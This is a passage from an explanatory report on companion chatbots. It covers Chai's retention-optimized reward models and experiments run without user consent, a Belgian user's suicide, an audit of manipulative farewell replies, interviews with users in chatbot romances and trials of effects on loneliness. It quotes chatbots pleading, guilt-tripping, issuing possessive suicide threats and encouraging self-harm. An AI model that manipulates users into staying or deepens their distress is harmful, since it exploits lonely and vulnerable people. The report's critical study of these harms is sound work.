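A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more than the comparison group. The blend beat GPT-3.5 on both measures while using about one-twentieth of the computing per reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that users found it more "engaging, entertaining and useful". The experiment measured how much people used it, so the claim that it was more useful is their interpretation.

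Their results also show that a month may be too short even for commercial purposes. Vicuna, one of the three small models, lost more users than the blend at the start but then lost the rest more slowly. The team estimated that Vicuna would have needed about a year to catch up.

The company has since shortened its experiments. Beauchamp told Latent Space that waiting 30 days was "insanely slow" and that Chai had cut the wait to about three hours. Anyone can submit a language model, and 5,000 of the app's users then compare its replies with another model's and choose the better one. Chai was testing at least 100 models a week. Beauchamp said the simplest version of the reward model predicts whether the user will respond to a message. If it predicts that the user won't, he said, "don't bother sending it".

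Asking people to choose between two replies at least consults their opinion, which counting messages does not, but it shows only which reply they like at that moment. Three hours is also far too short to notice that someone has begun to sleep badly or stopped seeing friends.

Beauchamp said a typical session lasts 90 minutes and includes 150 messages, compared with the 70 minutes he quoted for TikTok, and he thinks the time does people good. He argues that scrolling through videos leaves people feeling they have wasted an evening, while a conversation makes them feel they have taken part in something. Users with depression or eating disorders have told the company that the app helps. He also doesn't believe anyone can trick users into staying, since they can switch to a competitor in a minute. Some of this may well be right, and the testimony deserves weight, but it comes from people who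 stayed and chose to write in. Chai could test 100 models a week, so it could also have checked how a random sample of its users was doing.

By late 2026 Chai Research was advertising large-scale reinforcement learning on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it produces high-scoring replies, whereas best-of-N only selects them from several candidates. The company's page does not specify what the new training rewards, but it describes earlier work as "optimizing for user retention".

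### Did users agree to be in the experiments?

Irvine and colleagues do not mention consent, ethical review, telling users about the tests, or any way of opting out, either in the main text or in the appendix. Neither do Lu and colleagues. Users presumably accepted terms of service, but a general agreement of that kind does not tell them that an experiment will affect how the chatbot they confide in answers them for the next month. Two members of Irvine's team belonged to the University of Cambridge, and universities normally review research on people.

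In one experiment, the team slowed the chatbot's replies by a second or two and found that conversations became 3% and 6% shorter. Few users would mind that, and asking each of them for permission would be silly. Selecting replies to keep a lonely person talking is more serious, because it changes the advice and comfort that person gets.

The company needed separate consent to publish users' conversations. It released the anonymized conversations it had used in the research, and its training data alone contained 50 million partial ones. Removing names does not always conceal someone's identity. A nurse in a small town who describes her ward, her divorce and her son's illness may be easy for a colleague to recognize. She also cannot withdraw her conversations, since anyone may have downloaded a copy. In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte quotes a Reddit post in which Beauchamp wrote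 that the company had "not thought about" privacy.

Facebook caused an outcry with a much milder intervention. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock's *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014) describes a week-long experiment on 689,003 users in which the company hid some emotional posts from people's news feeds. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand in their own. The researchers argued that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. Cornell University had decided that its review board did not need to examine the study, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

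Koko, an online service where people give each other emotional support, faced a similar dispute in January 2023. Its co-founder Rob Morris announced that helpers had used GPT-3 to draft messages to about 4,000 people. Recipients rated these messages more highly than those humans had written alone, but Morris said the effect vanished once they learned that a machine had helped write them. Critics accused Koko of experimenting on people in distress without their consent. Morris replied that users had known about the feature and could choose whether to use it. Asked about the trial, the linguist Emily Bender told Vice that using such programs in sensitive situations meant taking "unknown risks" (*'He Would Still Be Here'*, 2023).

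If Morris was right about the ratings, Koko's experience gives operators a reason not to tell people, because telling them may spoil the effect. It is also a good argument for telling them, because people would want to know a fact that changes how they value a message of support before they rely on that message.

### Should product tests follow the rules for research?

In the United States, federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Chai's 30-day test fits that definition well, since it had random assignment, a comparison group and a published result that other companies could use. The rules mostly apply to institutions that take federal money, so a private company can usually run the same experiment without review. That is hard to defend from the user's point of view, because the risk to a lonely person does not depend on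 who pays the researchers. Independent review exists because researchers want things from an experiment that their subjects may not, such as the retention Chai wanted.

The usual reply is that companies change their products all the time, and that an untested change is no safer than a tested one. If Chai had given the new reward model to everybody at once, more people would have received it and the company would have learned less. People seem to be biased against such experiments. Michelle Meyer and colleagues, in *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), found that many people disapprove of randomly comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. It would also be absurd to send 100 models a week to a review board.

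This is a good defense of testing, but it works less well for Chai's tests. Experiments are useful because they can reveal harm, and these recorded only conversation length, retries, ratings and retention. If the winning reward model had made a thousand people more isolated, the results would have looked the same or better. Chai Research did acknowledge that trying out a bad model "may hurt user experience", and gave this as a reason for using conversation length as a more practical substitute for retention.

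Review could be proportionate to the change being tested. A one-second delay needs none. For a month-long change in how the chatbot responds to people, an operator could tell new users in a sentence or two that it compares versions, let them decline, and leave out anyone who is under age or shows signs of a crisis. It need not tell users which version they get, just as patients in a drug trial agree to take part without knowing whether they will get the placebo. Somebody without a stake in retention should decide in advance which signs of harm would stop the test. Irvine and colleagues could still have learned what they did with these safeguards in place.

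### The death of a Belgian user

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after talking for six weeks to Eliza, a chatbot on Chai. He was a health researcher with two young children and had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his life and that he would still be alive without it. According to Vice, the chat logs she gave the newspaper showed that Eliza had told him that his wife and children were dead and that he loved Eliza more than his wife.

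Chai adapted its language model from GPT-J, which a separate group, EleutherAI, had built. Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai, told Vice that blaming EleutherAI would be inaccurate because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. His answer was honest, and it means the operator is responsible for the chatbot's manner.

The case cannot prove that the chatbot caused the death, because no one can know what he would have done without it. Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023) reports that his widow had found his state of mind worrying before he turned to Eliza, though not to the point that she feared suicide. He had also withdrawn from family and friends, and his despair may have driven him to the chatbot as much as the chatbot deepened it. There is also no public evidence that the reward model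 selected the messages in question, and a language model trained on novels can produce declarations of jealous love without one.

An operator can fail in its duty of care even when nobody can prove what caused a death. With millions of users, Chai could foresee that some would be suicidal, and a chatbot they confide in is dangerous if it encourages suicide, whether or not a particular user acts on it. The measures the company relied on would not have revealed this danger, because they would count a man who talked to the app for six weeks as retained on day 30, regardless of what it said to him.

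Beauchamp told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" after hearing of the death to add a feature that displays helpful text beneath conversations about unsafe subjects. When Vice tried the app, it still gave dangerous answers when asked for help with suicide. Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, and fellow campaigners then filed two complaints with the Belgian authorities, objecting that the company had no process for assessing risks to users and rewarded outside developers for engagement rather than safety.

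Two years later, Chai's safeguards still had large gaps. In March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which covers July to September 2025. In that period, Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Instead, they received a reply from another model saying that what they had written was inappropriate. The company had the equivalent of 6.5 staff working on trust and safety. It took no action against users below its own minimum age, so children could have been among the people testing its models. A 2025 audit of goodbye messages also found manipulative replies on Chai. The company has since told eSafety that it redirects messages linked to certain harms in real time. It has offered no free access in Australia since March 2026.

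## Companion apps that urge users not to say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, although they could just close the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These phrases appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. They appeared in more than half of the longest conversations. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas, who teaches at Harvard Business School, points out that a goodbye signals to the app that a user is about to leave. An operator that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment to keep the user talking.

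### An audit of 1,200 goodbyes

To see how apps respond when a user says goodbye, the team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the team recorded the reply. The team repeated this 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

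| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming that the departure hurts | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Offering something the user would miss | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Holding the user back | "No, you're not going", after grabbing an arm | 13% |
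| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% |

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none. The average that the team reports, 37.4%, leaves Flourish out; with it, the figure is 31%. (Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* gives 43%, which does not match the working paper.)

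These averages combine alarming replies with mild ones such as "You're leaving already?", which few guests would find manipulative from a host. Claims of hurt and attempts to hold the user back appeared in at most 129 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps that used any tactics. That is about one in eight, which is still a lot for products with millions of users.

How an app makes money does not reliably predict its behavior. PolyBuzz and Talkie, the two worst, carry advertising, which fits the idea that advertising rewards operators for keeping users in the app. But Chai also carries advertising, and it did better than Replika, which doesn't. Chai's result is also surprising because the company had trained its system to favor replies that keep people talking.

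De Freitas and colleagues call their sample "real farewells", but only the replies were real, since no person was trying to leave. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team also picked popular characters at random, many of them presumably written by users for role-play. Users who choose a possessive vampire may want him to grab their arm when they say goodbye. The audit did not separate replies like his from those of characters meant to be ordinary friends, so it shows how often users would meet such replies, but not how often the replies would be unwelcome.

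### What the replies did to people

For the main experiment, the team built a companion called Jessie on GPT-4 and paid 1,161 adults $3 each to chat with it for 15 minutes. Participants then had to choose one of three farewells to send. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could then press a prominent button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

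| Jessie's reply | Seconds after goodbye | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| "Before you go" hook | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Holding the user back | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Claim of hurt | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

The hook, which worked best, was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The team's main claim is that such tactics raise engagement "up to 14×", but this roughly fits only the number of messages. People who got the hook sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who got the neutral goodbye, and the 14 seems to be the increase over the neutral group, rounded down. They wrote seven times as many words and stayed six times as long. The multiples are large partly because the neutral group did so little after the goodbye. At least three-quarters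 of them must have written nothing more.

The hook kept people for another 82 seconds. That hardly matters to one person on one evening, but an operator whose users say goodbye a million times a day would gain almost 23,000 hours of use daily if the effect lasted. Someone who has heard "one more thing" every night for a month will probably stop asking what it is, so the effect may fade.

The neutral goodbye was also a weak comparison, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while the hook practically requires an answer. Comparing the hook with a friendly question such as "Will you be around tomorrow?" would have shown how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from the ordinary habit of replying when someone speaks to us.

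### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Participants also rated how Jessie's reply had made them feel. Curiosity helped explain why the hook kept people, and anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, though not the extra time. Angry participants apparently wrote a short, sharp response and then left. Guilt explained none of the effects, which is unsurprising because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Enjoyment explained none of them either, so the replies did not keep people by making further chat seem more fun.

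The team read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. When Jessie pleaded with one person, they replied, "You have been more than enough." Another, whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed, suggested talking again after eight that evening. Others were less polite, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

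A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the hook with a neutral goodbye after chats of five and 15 minutes. The hook worked equally well after both. It raised curiosity by more than 15 points on a 100-point scale but did not change enjoyment. By the team's estimates, however, reported curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds of chat and about a quarter of an extra message. If the hook was roughly as powerful here as in the main experiment, most of its effect remains unexplained. Politeness seems a likely cause, as does a suspicion among paid participants that answering was part of the job.

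The final study examined the risk to the operator. The team showed 1,137 people a goodbye and a reply from an invented app, then asked for ratings out of 100. Their wish to quit the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the app grabbed the user's arm and 70 after it claimed to be hurt. After the hook, the average was 43, about the same as after the neutral reply. Ratings of whether the company should be liable followed a similar pattern, at 76 for both the grabbed arm and the claim of hurt. However, even the neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", scored 58 on liability, so people may not have understood the question. When asked whether the company deserved to be sued, they gave the neutral reply and the hook 17 each, and the grabbed arm 37.

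In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas concludes that operators may lose users over the crude tactics but will not lose them over the hook, the most effective tactic. De Freitas also suggests that regulators may need to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable.

These experiments provide little evidence about dependence. No participant had chatted with Jessie for more than 15 minutes, and most presumably didn't want a companion. Delaying a user's exit is also different from creating a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

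### Longer relationships and vulnerable users

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam. She said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When a man using ChatGPT as a companion mentioned that he was tired of studying, the chatbot asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

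The worst case involved a user-written character on Character.AI, based on a figure from a novel who has a mental illness. The woman who dated him had not read the book. He became possessive, objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party, and threatened to kill himself when she tried to break up. She knew he wasn't real but was still frightened, and says she is scared to try another relationship of this kind.

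Sixteen volunteers cannot show how common this is, and people with dramatic stories may have been more eager to take part. But Chen and Hiniker found guilt and a sense of obligation, which the experiments with Jessie did not. This suggests the experiments may understate how a plea affects an attached user.

A larger study of real conversations looked at how chatbots treat people who are already struggling, though it did not cover goodbyes. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analyzed about 47,000 messages. Those from Replika and Character.AI came from conversations that users had donated, and the rest from a four-week study of 110 people talking to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Another AI model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as inner distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven types. The researchers then estimated each chatbot's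 response policy, written π(a | s), which is the probability of a reply of type a when the user is in state s:

π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

Here Q is a score for each type of reply that accounts for what usually follows in the conversation. The team chose the scores that best explained the replies it observed. This technique, inverse reinforcement learning, reverses the usual training process by inferring from behavior the rewards that would explain it. It cannot determine what a company actually trained for, and overall it predicted replies about as well as simply counting them did.

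When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1's probability of offering practical help was 30 percentage points higher than Replika's. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI showed no dominant pattern, probably because the data mixed 112 characters. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions and more often set limits or referred them elsewhere. For inner distress, the probability of it asking a question fell by about eight percentage points a week. Chu and colleagues see these changes as gradual disengagement, although referring someone to a doctor in the fourth week may be the right response.

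Chu and colleagues regard follow-up questions as good support because they help people think a problem through instead of brooding on it. Replika does well on that measure, and in an exploratory comparison it asked more questions of users at higher psychological risk and agreed less with their beliefs. Chen and Hiniker, however, describe constant follow-up questions as "endless coaxing", and De Freitas and colleagues count a question after a goodbye as pressure. The same question can support a user or pressure them to stay, so an auditor needs to know what the user was trying to do when the chatbot asked it. Chu and colleagues could not have settled which of these Replika's questions did, because they had only 47 Replika conversations, all chosen by the users who donated them.

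### Are these tactics manipulation?

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence, because people can resist an influence they notice. The "before you go" hook fits this definition fairly well, since it conceals its purpose. It is also misleading, because a language model has no "one more thing" in mind and composes one only when the user asks. De Freitas told Karpas that people are bad at detecting the hook. Participants in his final study did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they were answering a direct question about a message in front of them, which is easier than noticing the hook in the middle of a chat.

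The grabbed arm and the tearful plea are not hidden. If only hidden influence were wrong, "one more thing" would be wrong and "I exist solely for you" would be acceptable, which seems backward. Disclosure would also solve the problem completely, which is doubtful. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas she thinks people respond socially to a companion even when they know it is a machine, a view Turkle shares. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) secretly gave a companion conversational goals for a month. When they told 22 people about these goals, some felt empowered and others disenchanted.

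Cass Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) offers a better test, under which influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection. Three-quarters of the people who went on talking to Jessie still said they were leaving, so the reply had changed what they did without changing their minds. This is good evidence that it bypassed their judgment. An offer of a selfie is harder to classify, because a user who wants the selfie has a reason to stay.

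The plea, too, looks like a reason to stay, as it would be if leaving really hurt somebody. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) explains what is wrong with it by describing manipulation as an attempt to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what is appropriate. Guilt is appropriate when you have hurt someone. If today's chatbots feel nothing, as Shevlin thinks highly likely, then a plea that makes users feel guilty for logging off pushes them into an emotion that the facts do not support.

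A third approach treats manipulation as the exploitation of a weakness. Politeness becomes a weakness when the other party never tires and earns money if the user stays longer, though it usually isn't one. Loneliness is a more obvious example. This account implies, and it seems right, that the same sentence can be harmless to a stranger and wrong when sent to someone like Mara, who has confided in a chatbot for a year and has few other people to talk to. The operator's knowledge of a user therefore matters too, because the stored history that makes a companion comforting also shows how much a plea to stay would affect her.

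Friends can use emotion to delay a goodbye without wronging anyone. When a friend says "Stay a bit longer, I've been low this week", she is telling the truth, and we can check by staying or by asking her about it tomorrow. She also wants comfort, which we might be glad to give. A chatbot's plea affects us because it resembles hers, but there is nobody to comfort.

The claim of hurt is manipulative on every account of manipulation except the one that defines it as hidden influence, and the hook is manipulative mainly because it misleads. "You're leaving already?" is usually polite. Whether grabbing the user's arm is manipulative depends on the fiction. A user who says "I must return to the castle" has invited a scene, but one who says "I think I'll log off now" has stepped out of the story, and a reply that pulls them back in ignores what they plainly meant.

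### Leaving a chat and leaving a companion

A user's consent probably survives a single evening in which the app resists their attempt to leave. Jessie's users could leave by pressing a button and confirming, and most of them soon did. Hesitating for eighty-two seconds does not cancel a person's agreement to use an app. But the operator cannot count those seconds as a sign that people wanted to stay, because they had just said they wanted to leave.

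A chatbot's plea to stay matters more when the user is trying to end the relationship for good. Participants in medical research may withdraw at any time without penalty. An investigator who told a departing participant "Please don't leave, I need you" would break that rule even if the participant was still free to go, because the pressure is itself a penalty, and it affects the most attached people most. Consent to using a companion chatbot should meet a similar standard. Some recent laws forbid such appeals to guilt.

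But removing the pleading would not make leaving easy. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to quit an app called Kindroid but went back because its characters moved their faces and waved so convincingly. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, attribute part of the difficulty to the lack of natural endings. Human relationships end or loosen when people move away, change jobs, marry or die. A companion stays available indefinitely, so the user has to choose to end the relationship, which can feel like abandonment or worse. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who had realized that his companion's existence depended on him. He stopped talking to her for about a day because he couldn't face her, and asked how she could go on if he were gone.

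Knox and colleagues present their account as hypotheses to test, and an endless relationship is not always bad. A housebound person may value a companion because it will not move away. They also do not recommend simply programming companions to die. Children were distressed when their Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, died of neglect. Some Tamagotchis, however, grew up, found a partner and left, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy departure like this might spare users some distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no major platform has designed a deliberate ending for its companions. Even a modest ending would help. When a user says she wants to stop, the app could thank her and tell her plainly that nobody will be waiting for her.

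### Pleading that nobody programmed

These companies may not have decided to make their chatbots beg users to stay. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the behavior came from training for engagement, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. Knox and colleagues add another possible cause, which is that language models learn from text in which lovers often plead with each other not to go. Chai's low rate of this behavior is also a reason not to assume that training for engagement explains everything. On several apps, the jealousy came from the user who wrote the character.

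An accidental plea to stay puts the same pressure on the user as a deliberate one, and we hold companies responsible for many things they did not intend. A toymaker, for example, has to check whether a doll's eyes can come loose. Whether an accidental plea counts as manipulation therefore matters less. It may not count if manipulation requires intent, since the language model presumably intends nothing and the operator never thought of the plea.

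Pleading is also easy to check for, so it falls within an operator's duty of care. De Freitas and colleagues recognized goodbyes with a list of 60 phrases and checked an app's replies with 200 short conversations. Any operator could do the same in a week, with far better data. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that human-like cues are so common in the industry that designers may not see them as an ethical problem. That might have excused a small company in 2022, but an operator that hasn't checked since the audit appeared in 2025 is choosing not to find out whether its app pleads with users.

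Flourish shows that apps can avoid pleading with users to stay. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) infers from Flourish's clean record that such manipulation is "a design choice". That is a little too strong as an account of how the pleading began, because Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways, including its purpose and its lack of user-written characters. But it is fair to call the pleading's continuation a choice when an operator knows about it and could remove it.

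Users who write characters share responsibility with the operator. Someone who writes a suicidal lover and publishes him without a warning bears some blame for what the character says to strangers. But the writer controls only the character's description. The operator supplies the model that turns the description into speech, decides which characters appear on the front screen, and is the only party able to notice that a user is trying to leave. It can let a character act jealous within the story but have him break character when a user says they are logging off or breaking up for good. Adults who want the drama to continue could opt in.

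In *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, an interview that did not deal with goodbyes, Rödder (2026) suggested to Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika and still advises it, that she was leaving a lot of responsibility to users. "No, the responsibility lies with the founders of these companion apps," she replied. She would rather the industry developed its own standards than have legislators impose them. Requiring companions to accept a goodbye would be an easy standard to start with, and anyone could check whether companies followed it by trying a list of parting phrases on their apps.

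## Trials of whether chatbot company makes people less lonely

The usual defense of companion chatbots is that they relieve loneliness, and researchers have tested this in several randomized trials. People generally feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. There is little evidence that they are less lonely a month later, and some evidence that they are slightly lonelier.

### Measuring loneliness

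Loneliness is the feeling of being isolated, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from how many people someone knows. A man with a large family can still be lonely. Researchers mostly measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. A short form has eight statements, such as "I lack companionship", and people rate how often each applies to them from 1 to 4. Totals run from 8 to 32, and higher scores mean more loneliness.

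The scale has a weakness when the company is artificial, because another of its statements is "I can find companionship when I want it." Someone who regards a chatbot as companionship will agree more strongly after installing one, and so score as less lonely, even if he sees nobody new. A hedonist would be satisfied with that if the user really feels better. Anyone who thinks friendship matters in itself would also want to know how much the user sees other people, which some of the trials asked about.

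Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread:

effect = (average in the chatbot group − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect of −0.1 means that the chatbot group scored half a point lower on average. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot user will be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time. Many effects in these studies are about this small.

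### Relief after a conversation

The best-known experiments on short-term relief are in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and three colleagues. According to his later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an assistant built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The companion seems to have helped mainly because people felt heard, which mattered more than how skillfully it conversed.

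These comparisons make the result more convincing than a before-and-after measurement alone would be. People who know that a study is about loneliness may report feeling better after almost anything, but if that explained the result, those who watched YouTube should have reported the same improvement. The experiments compared the chatbot with a stranger, though, so they do not show that it is as good as a friend.

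The team also had people use a companion every day for a week. Participants felt less lonely after each conversation, but the benefit did not build up from one day to the next. Temporary relief can still be worthwhile, and Mara may reasonably want an easier evening, but selling her the app as a cure would be misleading. Relief that wears off also gives users a reason to return each day, which benefits an operator that wants daily visits.

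### Changes over several weeks

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, gave each of 296 first-semester university students one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot the team designed to be an ideally supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. Sam worked no better than the journal, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a summary from the University of British Columbia, where Li works.

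The setup of the comparison somewhat favored the human. De Freitas's review notes that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. New students are also unusually well placed to help each other, because they are in the same situation and might meet for lunch. A housebound woman of 80 could expect less from a random stranger. Still, texting a peer costs almost nothing and can help two people at once. An operator that wanted to reduce loneliness could try introducing willing users to each other, but it would have to take care over safety.

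Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the 21-day trial that found word games more habit-forming than a companion chatbot. The trial also measured loneliness. Its 183 participants spent at least ten minutes a day either playing word games or talking to the chatbot. Overall, the chatbot had no effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Chatbot users reported a growing wish to connect with people during the first two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot satisfies the need for company. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with people. But they were not randomly assigned to see it that way, so a third factor, such as a sociable temperament, could explain both.

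Both trials had only 90 to 100 people in each group. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of perhaps 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations or more, so either chatbot may have helped or harmed people a little without the researchers noticing.

A French experiment was more than 40 times as large as either. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that researchers assigned half of 12,365 adults to have personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days, while the others lived as usual. People enjoyed the conversations, but by the end the chatbot group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and somewhat more depressed than the comparison group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Osmonbekov does not give effect sizes, and the effects may be very small, because a trial this large can detect differences of a twentieth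 of a standard deviation.

One of the French researchers, Louis Fréget, suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding. The assigned topic could also have had this effect, because the chatbot group had to talk about personal matters for a month, while nobody asked the comparison group to dwell on their lives. A third group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would have helped separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the topic.

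In a longer and more encouraging trial, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks became less lonely than students who got nothing, and they felt more connected to their university. De Freitas, whose review describes the trial, co-authored it. The app was meant to improve well-being, so the result is some evidence that chatbots can help when their makers aim for that, but weaker evidence about apps that sell romance or role-play.

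### What the MIT and OpenAI trial randomized

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. Four of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better or worse than going without, though people often cite it as evidence that chatbots make users lonely.

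The team randomly assigned people to nine groups, which differed in how they communicated with ChatGPT (by text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and what they talked about (personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked). The differences between the groups were mostly small. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice initially seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

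The team did not randomize how much people used ChatGPT. It asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day and let them decide whether to do more. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent, and socialized less. Heavy use may have caused this, or lonely people may have had more reason to chat. A third factor, such as losing a job, could also give someone more time for ChatGPT and fewer people to see. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were on the first day, but not for later events they didn't record, such as a breakup in the second week.

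### How a harmless chatbot can look harmful

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are lonely and score 24 on the eight-item scale, while the other 800 score 14. A companion app that has no effect on loneliness becomes available. It appeals more to lonely people, so 40% of them start using it, compared with 10% of the rest.

| | Lonely people | Other people | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
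| Users | 80 | 80 | 19.0 |
| Non-users | 120 | 720 | 15.4 |

A survey would find users 3.6 points lonelier than non-users even though the app had no effect on loneliness. That gap is much bigger than any the trials found. The app could even look harmful while helping people. If it lowered every lonely user's score by two points, users would average 18.0, still 2.6 points more than non-users.

Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decided who got the app, each half of the town would have about 100 lonely people and 400 others, and both halves would average 16. Any later gap larger than chance would produce would be due to the app.

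Even when researchers follow the same people over time, they can wrongly blame the app for loneliness that something else caused. For example, two neighbors might be equally content in January, but one is widowed in June and starts using the app in July. By December she is lonelier than her neighbor and uses a chatbot more. Adjusting for their January scores would not account for her spouse's death, which came later, so the app would appear to have made her lonelier.

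### A year of Character.AI and a twelve-month panel

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. It measured well-being with six questions on life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, relied on them more for company or confided in them more had slightly lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for much of the link.

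The link between chatbot use and lower well-being through less time with people was tiny. A person whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and a drop of one standard deviation in that time went with well-being 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 standard deviations, or a few hundredths of a point on the seven-point scale.

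The direction of cause is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the second survey, alongside the questions on current well-being and chatbot use. How much people had used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. In a check that combined the two measurements of use, the link weakened as the team gave the earlier one more weight. This could be because people turned to chatbots after their lives got worse, as the widow did, or because chatbots harmed them quickly.

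Most of the people who did not return had left the website where the team recruited them. Those who did return had used chatbots less intensively and been less happy at the start than those who did not. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but part of that fall must reflect who answered. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so many people evidently manage to quit.

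Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial with Sam, followed more than 2,000 people for twelve months. They found that lonelier people later turned to AI for company more, and that people who did so were later lonelier. Folk told 404 Media that this suggested a negative feedback loop, but he warned against calling it a spiral because other changes in people's lives could explain the pattern. He compared chatbots to "social junk food", which is pleasant but may not nourish people as human relationships do.

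### Giving up AI for two weeks

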